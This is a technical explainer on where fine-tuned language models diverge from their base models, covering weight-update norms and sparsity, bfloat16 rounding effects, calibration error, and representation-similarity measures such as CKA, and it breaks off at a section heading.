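# Where Fine-Tuned Language Models Diverge from Their Base Models, Layer by Layer

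## Base models, fine-tuned models and the question of depth

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. Developers usually train one in two phases. They first train a network on trillions of words and fragments to predict what comes next, which produces a base model. They then train the base model further on example conversations, judgements about which of two answers is better, or problems with checkable answers, which produces a fine-tuned model. A chat model is a fine-tuned model that follows instructions in conversation.

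A fine-tuned model begins as an exact copy of its base model, and ordinary fine-tuning does not change the architecture. The two models therefore have the same layers in the same order, so researchers can compare them layer by layer to find where they differ. Fine-tuned models tend to give their answers higher probabilities than their accuracy justifies, usually more so than their base models. Comparing the layers could help show whether this overconfidence comes from an adjustment in the last step before the output or from changes throughout the network.

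### From a token to a probability

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which work on tokens (words or parts of words). *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a transformer's computation in a way that suits comparison by layer. The example used here is the last token, "is", in the prompt "The capital of France is".

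The model's embedding matrix has one row of numbers for each token in its vocabulary, and the row for "is" becomes the starting vector. In the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, this vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) reports 5,120 entries and 64 layers for the 32-billion-parameter version.

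Each layer contains two blocks. The attention block computes a weighted mixture of information from the vectors at this position and at earlier ones, which is how "France" can affect what happens at "is". The feed-forward block then works on each position alone. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to the resulting numbers (these are the neurons), and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size. Both blocks add their output to the vector and leave the old contents in place:

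$$a^{l} = h^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^{l}(h^{l-1}), \qquad h^{l} = a^{l} + \mathrm{FFN}^{l}(a^{l})$$

Here $h^{l}$ is the hidden state, the vector for one token position after layer $l$. The running sum that carries it from layer to layer is the residual stream. (The formulas leave out the rescaling that models also apply at various points to keep training stable.) The hidden state at any depth is the starting vector plus every update so far. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) concludes from this that the residual stream is the only channel through which the parts of a transformer affect one another. So if two models differ at layer 5, the difference stays in the sum at layers 6, 20 and 32 unless a later update cancels it.

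The readout follows the last layer. It applies a final normalisation and then an unembedding matrix, which turns the hidden state into one score, called a logit, per vocabulary token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, where $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$.

Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. The last step, softmax, turns these into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Doubling every logit changes the probabilities to about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The ranking and the chosen token stay the same, but that token's probability rises by about 20 percentage points.

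### The stages of training

Language models are trained in stages, each starting from the checkpoint (the saved weights) of the previous one. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a family of open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a typical order. Pretraining teaches the network to predict the next token on a mostly web-based corpus, which contains 15.1 trillion tokens for the largest model in that family. Mid-training keeps the same objective but uses a smaller set of selected data, about 1.9 trillion tokens in this case. In OLMo 2, mid-training uses 5 to 10 per cent of the computation for the base model.

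Post-training covers the stages that shape behaviour. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, used three of the four common methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes pairs of answers and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse.
- Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards the model only when a check, such as comparison with the known solution of a maths problem, confirms its answer.

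The remaining method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), replaces that check with a second model that predicts which answers people would prefer.

The distinction between base and fine-tuned models is blurred because base models may also train on instruction data. The pool from which Walsh and colleagues drew OLMo 2's mid-training data includes 17 billion tokens of it. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) deliberately added instructions and worked reasoning to the successor family's mid-training mix to prepare the model for post-training. Such a base model has already trained on text much like a chat model's output. If it differs little from its fine-tuned version, part of the reason may be that it learned some of the same behavior in mid-training.

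When a developer releases only a base model and a final chat model, any difference between them is the combined effect of every stage in between. Checkpoints from each stage let researchers separate these effects. Tülu 3, which starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, has a public checkpoint for each of its SFT, DPO and RLVR stages. OLMo 2 follows the same post-training recipe and adds thousands of checkpoints from earlier training. Such releases were scarce for a long time, and *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) argues that this scarcity slowed progress in understanding what each stage does.

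*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports how often OLMo 2 7B failed a recall test at different stages of training. The base model failed 194 times in 400, the SFT checkpoint 58 times, the DPO checkpoint 49 and the final one 48. Nearly all of the improvement came in the first stage, SFT. This does not prove that imitation training is more powerful than preference training, because SFT comes first and so has the most left to change. Ettinger and colleagues released a useful control for this problem, a set of Olmo 3 models that go straight from the base model to RLVR.

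Researchers also have to compare a fine-tuned model with its actual parent. *Coopshift* (2026) notes that InternLM2-7B is easy to mistake for the parent in its family because it has the plainest name. The actual parent is InternLM2-Base-7B, and InternLM2-7B had extra pretraining that a comparison would wrongly count as an effect of fine-tuning. Olmo 3 presents a milder problem. Its Instruct model branches off after a round of SFT on reasoning traces, as *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) explains, so two rounds of SFT separate the base model from the first Instruct checkpoint. Lists of checkpoints, including the one in *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), often show both rounds as a single arrow.

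### Why a common ancestor matters

Two models can have identical shapes and still resist comparison. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, gives the reason. The order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary: exchange neuron 3 with neuron 800, move their incoming and outgoing weights along with them, and the network computes exactly what it did before. In matrix form, with $W_1$ and $W_2$ as the two weight matrices, $\phi$ as a function that acts on each number separately, and $P$ as a matrix that reorders the neurons,

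$$W_2 P^{\top} \phi(P W_1 x) = W_2 P^{\top} P\, \phi(W_1 x) = W_2\, \phi(W_1 x)$$

A layer with $d$ neurons has $d!$ equivalent orderings, and each feed-forward block in OLMo 2 7B has 11,008 neurons. Networks trained from different random weights generally settle into different orderings, so subtracting one network's weights from the other's yields large differences even where the two have learned the same thing.

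Reordering the neurons would only partly solve the problem, because many have no counterpart. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) took five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random initialization and correlated the activity of every pair of neurons over 100 million tokens. Between 1 and 5 per cent of neurons had partners that consistently responded to the same inputs. Hidden states are also hard to match entry by entry. Ferrando and colleagues point out that where vectors pass only through linear maps, one can rotate the whole space and undo the rotation in the next matrix. Entry 17 of one model's hidden state therefore need not correspond to entry 17 of another's.

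Fine-tuning mostly avoids this problem because it starts from the arrangement of neurons that pretraining has already settled. Neuron 800 in layer 12 of a chat model, for example, descends from neuron 800 in layer 12 of its base. Crisostomi cites this inherited arrangement as part of the reason that averaging the weights of several models fine-tuned from the same base often produces a model that works well. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, relied on the same correspondence when they picked out a small group of last-layer neurons in base and fine-tuned models, compared their index numbers, and found that most matched.

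A fine-tuned model starts from its base model's weights, so each neuron has a counterpart at the same position in the other model. But further training can change what a neuron does, and it seems reasonable to trust the correspondence less the longer and heavier that training is.

### Credence, confidence and calibration

Philosophers use "credence" to mean a degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1. A person with a credence of 0.7 that Canberra is the capital of Australia thinks it likely but would not be very surprised to be wrong.

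It is not obvious that a language model's probabilities are degrees of belief, because softmax spreads probability over tokens rather than propositions. "Canberra", "The" and "It" could each begin a sentence that gives the same answer, so the probability of that answer is split among them. Researchers therefore measure a quantity they call confidence, which they define in more than one way. Du and colleagues use the probability of the token that the model outputs. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) averages the token probabilities over a whole answer.

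Calibration is the agreement between confidence and the frequency of being right. A model is perfectly calibrated if, among all the answers to which it assigns confidence $q$, a fraction $q$ are correct. The usual score for departures from this ideal is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between average accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and weights each gap by the bin's share of the answers:

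$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here is an invented case with 100 answers and three bins.

| Confidence range | Answers | Mean confidence | Share correct | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.33 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | 30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.67 to 1 | 50 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

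The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.14. Most of it comes from the top bin, where the model is overconfident, assigning 0.90 on average but getting 70 per cent of answers right. The model is slightly underconfident in the bottom bin, but the total doesn't show this because ECE ignores the direction of each gap. A model that gave every answer a confidence of 0.6 and got 60 per cent of them right would have a perfect ECE of zero, although its confidence would be useless for telling good answers from bad. A low ECE also doesn't show that a model has credences, since a weather table with good historical frequencies is well calibrated too.

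### Late and distributed divergence

Tan and colleagues found that the fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 were worse calibrated than their base models on trivia questions, and others report the same pattern. It is unclear where in the network the extra confidence arises.

In the three-logit example, the base model might give its most likely token a probability of 0.67, and the fine-tuned model might give it 0.87. The two models may have almost the same hidden states for thirty layers, with fine-tuning only widening the gaps between the logits at the end. Or the hidden states may already differ by the middle of the network, and the fine-tuned model's later layers may process them much as the base model's later layers would. Both explanations can produce exactly the same output probabilities, so testing the outputs alone can't distinguish them.

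In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asks whether post-training changes what a model represents or how the model turns that representation into an answer. The question draws on the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Chunting Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023. It holds that a model acquires its knowledge in pretraining and that post-training mainly teaches format and style. Laubrock uses "readout" to mean the whole route from representation to answer, not just the final normalisation and unembedding matrix, so a change to the readout in this sense may occur in early or middle layers.

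The difference between a base model and its fine-tuned version can be measured on a fixed set of prompts and plotted against depth. Divergence is late if the models stay similar until the last layers and differ there, and distributed if they differ through much of their depth. These terms help to keep the observations separate from their interpretation.

"Distributed" and "late" both describe a curve, which depends on the measure and the prompts as much as on the models. Fine-tuning might change the weights of every layer a little while the models' intermediate predictions stay close almost to the end. The same pair of models would then be distributed on one measure and late on the other. A difference can also show up far from the layers that cause it. In two model families with stage-by-stage checkpoints, Laubrock traced a change in the models' answers to weights in the early layers. Neither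 term implies anything about belief, since a late curve is equally compatible with a model that has credences and misreports them and with a model that has none.

Researchers can compare a base model and its fine-tuned version in four respects:

- Their weights. One subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's, layer by layer, and measures the size of the result. This requires no prompts.
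- Their activations. One runs the same text through both models and asks how alike the hidden states are at each depth.
- Their decoded predictions. The logit lens applies a model's own readout to an intermediate hidden state, as if no further layers followed, and the tuned lens first applies a correction learned for each layer; *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes both. One can then ask at which layer the two models begin to favour different tokens.
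- Their behaviour after a swap. One moves a layer or a hidden state from one model into the other, lets the remaining layers run, and looks at the answer. Because this is an intervention, it can show that a difference at some depth changes the output, which the other comparisons can only suggest.

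## How much each layer's weights change

The weight comparison is the simplest of these four, and it does not depend on the choice of prompts. For a matrix with base weights $W_0$ and fine-tuned weights $W_1$, the update is $\Delta W = W_1 - W_0$. An update can contain billions of numbers, so researchers summarize it with a few numbers per matrix or per layer. Much of the apparent disagreement between their findings comes from using different summaries.

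### Size, sparsity and rank

The usual measure of size is the Frobenius norm. One squares every entry of the update, adds the squares and takes the square root:

$$\|\Delta W\|_F = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} (\Delta W_{ij})^2}$$

*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) combines the four matrices in a layer's attention block by taking the square root of the sum of their squared norms. Large matrices tend to have large norms, so a fair comparison between layers often requires the relative norm, $\|\Delta W\|_F / \|W_0\|_F$. For example, an update of norm 1 to a matrix of norm 100 has a relative norm of 0.01.

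*Sparse but Critical* (2026) uses a similar ratio, which divides the summed absolute changes by the summed absolute weights of the base and fine-tuned models combined. After SFT, the ratio is 0.00347 for one model and 0.00944 for another, so the changes added up to roughly 0.7 and 1.9 per cent of the original weights. The ratios are much lower after reinforcement learning.

Update sparsity is the share of weights that stay the same. It requires a tolerance $\tau$, the largest difference that still counts as no change. With $n$ weights in total,

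$$\mathrm{sparsity} = 1 - \frac{\#\{i : |\theta^{1}_i - \theta^{0}_i| > \tau\}}{n}$$

where $\theta^0_i$ and $\theta^1_i$ are the values of weight $i$ before and after training.

The rank of an update is the number of independent directions in which it can change the layer's output. Rank and sparsity are easy to confuse. If training changes every weight on the diagonal of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and no others, the update has full rank even though it changes only one weight in 4,096. An update that adds the same nonzero numbers to every row changes the whole matrix but has rank 1.

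None of these quantities fixes how much the layer's output moves. Take an update of norm 1 with a single non-zero entry:

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta W \begin{pmatrix} 10 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 10 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta W \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 10 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both inputs have norm 10. The update shifts the output by 10 for the input that lines up with it and leaves the output unchanged for the other. If the update had the same norm spread evenly over 4,096 independent directions, it would shift the output by at most about 0.16 for any input of norm 10. The real effect depends on the hidden states that text produces in the model, which the update's norm does not measure.

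### Supervised fine-tuning changes the top layers most

In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape ...*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) trained 1,070 models from 12 base models of around 7 billion parameters. They used ten datasets covering general instructions, code, mathematics and older language tasks, mostly taking 1,000 examples from each. They tested the trained models on 12 benchmarks and reported mainly on ten of the base models.

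They placed each layer on a scale from 0 at the input to 1 at the output. The size of a layer's weight change rises towards the output, but its correlation with the model's overall gain in accuracy peaks at about 0.6, or roughly layer 19 of 32. So the layers that changed most were not the ones whose changes best predicted improvement.

*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* also finds the largest attention-weight changes near the output, and attributes them to those layers' closeness to the training loss. If that is right, the top layers may change a lot in every run, successful or not, and the size of their change would be a poor indicator of success. Some of the change may also be unnecessary. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) reports that accuracy holds up when a substantial part of the net change from SFT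 is removed.

Two other findings by Harada and colleagues also point to the middle layers. Patterns of weight change were most similar across base models there, and at about the same depth, the fine-tuned models' representations of the training text began to occupy more dimensions than the base models' did. But all of this evidence is correlational. A useful dataset might both raise accuracy and change the middle layers' weights, without the weight changes causing the higher accuracy. The study also measured benchmark performance, and the layer that matters for accuracy may not be the one that matters for confidence.

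### Reinforcement learning seems to leave most weights alone

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared public checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, in which they include DPO and related preference methods. They counted a weight as unchanged if its two values differed by no more than 0.00001. By that measure, reinforcement learning left between 68.5 and 96 per cent of weights unchanged, which they summarise as an update to 5–30 per cent of the model. The SFT stages they examined left only 6 to 15 per cent unchanged.

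Mukherjee and colleagues examined two models layer by layer and found that nearly every matrix had a similar share of changed weights, so the small update was not concentrated in a few layers. Only the normalisation layers stayed almost unchanged. The updates were also close to full rank, with average ranks of 99.2 to 99.8 per cent of the maximum in four models.

Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated two training runs from the start, freezing every weight that had not changed in the original run. One run used DPO and the other used PRIME, a reinforcement learning method that also rewards intermediate steps. The new models matched or beat the originals on the chosen tests. The new and original models agreed on 94.0 per cent of their weights under DPO and 90.5 per cent under PRIME, and on all of them when the tolerance was raised to 0.0001. Training only the weights that had changed in the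 original run was therefore enough to reproduce the result, at least in these two cases.

Full-rank updates are not specific to reinforcement learning. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) reports them for every training algorithm tested, including SFT. Strict rank also counts a barely used direction the same as a dominant one. *The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, 2026) uses effective rank, which takes the size of each direction into account. For a chess-playing version of Qwen3-14B, Alibaba's 14-billion-parameter model, it reports an average effective rank of 2.5 for reinforcement learning updates. The training method, LoRA, capped the rank at 32, so this does not contradict the full-rank results for ordinary training. A full-rank update could still have most of its norm in a few directions.

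Studies conflict more seriously on what share of weights change at all. In *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that about 98 per cent of Qwen3-14B's parameters changed after either SFT or reinforcement learning.

### How rounding hides small changes

Most language models store and use their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. It covers a large range of magnitudes but has only 7 bits for the digits of each number, so the gaps between neighbouring values are wide. For example, the range from 1/64 to 1/32 is divided into 128 equal steps of about 0.000122.

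Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, explain how these gaps absorb an update. Consider a weight with a stored value of about 0.02:

1. The training program computes a gradient, which gives the direction in which the weight should move. About 99 per cent of weights had non-zero gradients at each step in their experiments, so the sparsity does not start here.
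2. Adam, the standard optimiser, converts the gradient into a step. Its size is usually close to the learning rate, which was 0.000003 in these runs.
3. The program adds the step to a master copy of the weight in FP32, a 32-bit format that is fine enough to record it.
4. Before the model next processes text, the program rounds the master copy to bfloat16. The rounded value stays the same until the master copy has moved by more than half a gap, or about 0.000061.

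About 21 steps in the same direction would therefore change the stored weight, but steps in varying directions might never change it. The threshold is roughly the weight's size divided by 256, so larger weights need larger updates.

Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, measured the same effect in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They trained it with GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm that scores several answers to a prompt against one another. For each number format, they recorded the share of weights left unchanged from one update to the next.

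| Number format | Weights unchanged per update (%) |
|---|---|
| FP32 | 0.54 |
| FP16 | 97.57 |
| bfloat16 | 99.39 |
| FP8 | 99.93 |

At full precision, then, reinforcement learning changed almost every weight. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training in FP32, the resulting models performed identically, but their weight updates were not sparse.

The figures in the table describe single updates, and small changes accumulate over a training run. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared checkpoints from before and after full runs and found that 36 to 92 per cent of bfloat16 weights were unchanged after RLVR, against 0.6 to 18.8 per cent after SFT.

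Learning rates probably explain much of that contrast. Miahi and Belilovsky found that GRPO became unstable above a rate of about 0.000005, while Bai and colleagues describe an SFT run at 0.00005. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate in reinforcement learning, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. Mukherjee and colleagues instead attribute the sparsity mainly to training on text close to what the model already produces. Both explanations could hold, since such text may require smaller changes. However, only rounding explains why the sparsity vanishes in FP32.

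Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding is only part of the explanation, because separate runs tend to change the same weights. They compared five RLVR models that had the same starting point but different data and algorithms. For one attention matrix in the thirteenth layer, the average overlap between two runs' sets of changed weights was 0.58, compared with 0.43 expected by chance. The changed weights were also smaller than average. The researchers think that the pretrained weights steer reinforcement learning towards changing particular weights, and that rounding makes the pattern visible.

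To test this, they rotated or reordered parts of two layers without changing the model's outputs. The overlap fell to chance in those layers and stayed high elsewhere, which is good evidence that the pattern depends on how the pretrained weights are arranged. But the test does not fully separate steering from rounding, because a rotation also changes which weights are small, and small weights cross the rounding threshold most easily.

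### Tolerance, format and the 98 per cent figure

A fixed tolerance also distorts the comparison. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a weight doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002, a change of about 134 bfloat16 steps, but a tolerance of 0.00001 treats the two values as equal. The researchers therefore set the tolerance in proportion to each weight, and so small that two values effectively count as equal only if their stored bits are identical.

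*Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the fixed tolerance to some of the same public models, which allows a direct comparison. Both reinforcement learning models in the table start from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already undergone SFT on outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model.

| Fine-tuned model | Method | Unchanged at fixed tolerance, Wu and colleagues (%) | Unchanged in bfloat16, Zhu and colleagues (%) |
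|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | GRPO | 77.36 | 53.8 |
| DeepCoder-1.5B-Preview | GRPO | 70.30 | 45.5 |

These results differ by more than 20 percentage points depending on the rule for counting a change. Even under a single rule, the training method alone does not determine how many weights change. At the fixed tolerance, Wu and colleagues found that 60.39 per cent of the weights were unchanged in an SFT model, but only 46.53 per cent in a reinforcement learning model.

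Differences in number format and tolerance can explain why Bai and colleagues counted 98 per cent of weights as changed while Mukherjee and colleagues counted 5–30 per cent. A strict comparison of high-precision copies would find that nearly every weight had changed, while a tolerant comparison of rounded copies of the same models would find few changes. Bai and colleagues took their 14-billion-parameter models from an earlier project, and Zhu and colleagues appear to have measured them too. In bfloat16, Zhu and colleagues found 68.3 per cent of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning and 18.8 per cent after SFT.

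The sizes of the changes are harder to reconcile. Bai and colleagues report total changes of 29,462 and 29,034 for two SFT models and 29,134 for the reinforcement learning model. A tolerance affects how many changes are counted but has little effect on their total size. The SFT run also used a learning rate fifty times higher, so one would expect it to move the weights much further.

A mistaken reference model, similar to the confusion over InternLM2's parent, would explain this better. Alibaba uses the name Qwen3-14B for a model that has already been post-trained from Qwen3-14B-Base. If Qwen3-14B is subtracted from two other models trained from Qwen3-14B-Base, both differences include the same large gap between the parent and Alibaba's post-trained model, which could swamp the effects of the new training. *GRRR* (Qi, Tang and Zhu, 2026) lists Qwen3-14B as the starting point for this pair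 of models, and also reports that the SFT and reinforcement learning updates are nearly identical in size and direction. Zhu and colleagues used Qwen3-14B-Base and found a clear difference. Bai and colleagues describe their reference only as the Qwen3-14B base, so it is an inference that they used the post-trained model. If it is correct, the 98 per cent figure is poor evidence about reinforcement learning.

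### The layer profiles and the output head

Wu and colleagues plotted the share of unchanged weights by layer for 7-billion-parameter models. RLVR changed the transformer layers to a similar extent throughout the network, as Mukherjee and colleagues also found. It changed the token embeddings and the output head (the unembedding matrix) little. SFT changed the transformer layers and the output head most.

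By this count, RLVR changes weights throughout the network. SFT's changes appear somewhat later, because it alters the head and because Harada and colleagues found that its changes grow towards the top. However, the two SFT results use different measures. Wu and colleagues counted changed weights, so a layer whose weights all move slightly has the same sparsity as one whose weights all move a lot. Harada and colleagues measured the size of the changes.

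A change in the head could contribute to overconfidence by widening the gaps between logits, even if the hidden states stay the same. The RLVR profile gives some reason to doubt that this is the main cause of overconfidence after reinforcement learning, but a few changed weights can still have a large effect. The readout also includes a final normalisation, whose weights multiply every entry of the hidden state. Those weights appear almost unchanged in these studies, but rounding would hide small changes. A normalisation weight near 1 has to change by about 0.004 before its bfloat16 value changes, which would take about 1,300 steps in one direction at a learning rate of 0.000003.

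### Where training acted and what it did

The norm of each layer's weight change measures how far fine-tuning moved that layer's weights. Several experiments suggest that it is a poor guide to how the change affected the model.

Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a quantity that predicts how much a model forgets when it learns something new. They trained a small image network on handwritten digits and clothing, trained it further on the digits alone, and measured how much of its skill with clothing it lost. The best predictor was how far the network's output probabilities on the digits shifted during the further training, measured by KL divergence. It explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting, while three measures of weight change explained between 34 and 58 per cent. Some networks forgot little even though their weights changed a lot, and others forgot a lot after small weight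 changes. In language models the KL divergence explained 71 per cent of the variation, which is still a strong relationship.

Zhu and colleagues found that separate RLVR runs tend to change the same weights. Wu and colleagues compared pairs of RLVR-trained models and found that the directions of their weight changes were nearly orthogonal, or about as unrelated as two random updates. A map of changed weights could therefore look much the same for two models even though training had moved those weights in unrelated directions.

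Qi and colleagues also tested which part of an update produces the improvement. They used the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into components that each map one input pattern to one output pattern with a certain strength. An update can change the strengths of existing components, connect input patterns to different output patterns, or use patterns that the original matrix did not use. They removed the strength changes from each update and tested the rest on five mathematics benchmarks. For 24 of 25 training steps that had improved the model by at least a point, the reduced update scored within 4.3 points of the full one.

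The exception was the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, which lost 20.3 points and often fell into long loops of reconsidering its answer. In a series of models built on Qwen3-8B-Base, removing the changes in strength lowered the score by 4.3 points, while removing a random part of the update with the same norm lowered it by 15.2. Parts of an update with equal norms can therefore have very different effects on performance.

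In the same study, when reinforcement learning followed SFT, the norm of its update was 0.004 to 0.17 times that of the two stages' combined update. A plot of weight changes from the base model to the final model therefore mostly shows the changes from SFT, even if reinforcement learning had a large effect on behaviour.

These tests measured accuracy, which a change in confidence could leave unaffected. Qi and colleagues had each model always choose its most likely token. Doubling all the logits would make the model much more confident without changing any of these choices, as in the three-logit example. So the changes in strength that were unnecessary for the mathematics scores might still affect calibration.

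## How CKA and other measures compare two models' activations

Outside the readout, a change in weights can affect a model's output only by changing its hidden states. Researchers therefore run the same text through the base and fine-tuned models and compare their hidden states. The usual measure is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019) adapted for neural networks. CKA gives each layer a similarity score from 0 to 1, and researchers plot the scores against depth.

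### Building the score

Linear CKA, the version in general use, takes five steps:

1. Run the same $n$ inputs through both models and record one hidden state per input at the chosen layer. Stack the base model's states as the rows of a matrix $X$ and the fine-tuned model's as the rows of $Y$, in the same order.
2. Centre both matrices by subtracting each column's average, so that every column averages zero over the inputs.
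3. Within each model, take the dot product of every pair of rows. The result is an $n$ by $n$ table of similarities between inputs, $XX^{\top}$ for the base model and $YY^{\top}$ for the fine-tuned one.
4. Multiply the two tables entry by entry and add up the products. The sum is large if the inputs that are similar in one model are also similar in the other.
5. Divide by the sizes of the two tables, which keeps the score between 0 and 1.

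In symbols,

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\langle XX^{\top},\, YY^{\top}\rangle_F}{\|XX^{\top}\|_F\,\|YY^{\top}\|_F} = \frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F}$$

where $\langle A, B\rangle_F$ is the sum of the entry-by-entry products. The second form compares the columns of the two matrices instead of their rows and gives the same number.

Rotating or reflecting all of a model's hidden states doesn't change the dot products between them, so it doesn't change CKA. Step 2 removes the effect of adding the same vector to every state, and step 5 removes the effect of multiplying every state by the same number.

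Kornblith and colleagues wanted these properties because they were comparing networks trained separately, whose neurons come in arbitrary orders. They showed that CKA could match the corresponding layers of networks trained from different random weights, where earlier measures failed. They also found that a nonlinear version usually gave similar results.

### An erased feature and a reversed one

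Suppose a hidden state has only two entries, and four statements produce the states (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1) in the base model. The first entry might depend on the statement's language, and the second on whether the statement is true.

Now suppose fine-tuning erases the second feature, so that the states become (10, 0), (10, 0), (−10, 0) and (−10, 0). True and false statements have become indistinguishable at this layer. But the first input's similarities to the four inputs only change from 101, 99, −99 and −101 to 100, 100, −100 and −100, and the other rows of the table change just as little. The score is

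$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{160{,}000}{400.02 \times 400} \approx 0.99995$$

If fine-tuning instead reverses the sign of the second entry, CKA is exactly 1, because a sign change is a reflection. But a later layer that treats a positive second entry as "true" would now produce the opposite answer for all four inputs. Adding the constant vector (0, 10) to every state also leaves CKA at 1, but the second entry is then 11 or 9, so the same later layer would treat every statement as true.

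Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, explain why small features have so little effect on CKA. When two sets of states differ only in how strongly they vary along shared directions, CKA depends on the fourth power of those strengths, so a feature a tenth the size of another has one ten-thousandth of the weight.

### Other measures and what leaves them unchanged

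CKA compares relations between inputs. Some alternatives do the same, while others compare the two models' states for each input directly.

| Measure | What one computes | Changes that leave it the same |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal Procrustes distance | The distance that remains after centring, scaling and the best possible rotation or reflection | Rotation, reflection, uniform scaling, a constant shift |
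| Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) | The average correlation between best-matched combinations of entries | Any invertible linear change, including stretching one feature and shrinking another |
| SVCCA | CCA after dropping the directions with least variance | As for CCA if the same directions remain, and any change confined to dropped directions |
| PWCCA | CCA with more weight on combinations that account for more of one model's activity | Uniform scaling, a constant shift, and any invertible linear change to the other model |
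| Nearest-neighbour overlap | The share of each input's $k$ nearest inputs that both models have in common | Any change that keeps the same inputs nearest |
| Cosine similarity | The cosine of the angle between the two states for one input, averaged over inputs | Changes in the length of any state |
| Mean shift | The distance between the two models' average states | Any change that leaves the average in place |
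| L2 distance | The straight-line distance between the two states for one input, averaged over inputs | None, except changes that happen to cancel out in the average |

*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* and *Beyond Perplexity* (2026) both use cosine similarity alongside CKA. The first also uses mean shift, and the second uses L2 distance. Shenfeld and colleagues describe a hybrid called CKNNA, which applies the CKA formula only to pairs of inputs that are near neighbours in both models.

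In the four-input example, these measures give the following values. CCA is the mean squared correlation, nearest-neighbour overlap uses $k = 1$, and the Procrustes distance is squared and runs from 0 to 2.

| Measure | Second feature erased | Second feature reversed | (0, 10) added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.99995 | 1 | 1 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.0099 | 0 | 0 |
| CCA | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
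| Nearest-neighbour overlap | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.995 | 0.980 | 0.71 |
| Mean shift | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| L2 distance | 1 | 2 | 10 |

The first four measures do not change when the feature is reversed. Cosine similarity falls only to 0.98, because the large first entry also dominates the angle. The L2 distance of 2 is easier to notice, but it means little without comparing it to the length of the states, which is about 10.

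CCA responds most strongly to the erased feature because it gives large and small features equal weight. This also makes it fragile, because CCA would return to 1 if fine-tuning shrank that feature to a thousandth of its size instead of erasing it.

Kornblith and colleagues proved a limit on any measure that is unaffected by every invertible linear change to the hidden states. If each state has at least as many entries as there are inputs, the measure generally gives the same score whatever the states are. Plain CCA is such a measure, so with 1,000 prompts and 4,096 entries per state, it gives no information about how similar the two models' states are.

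### Why a common ancestor changes the choice

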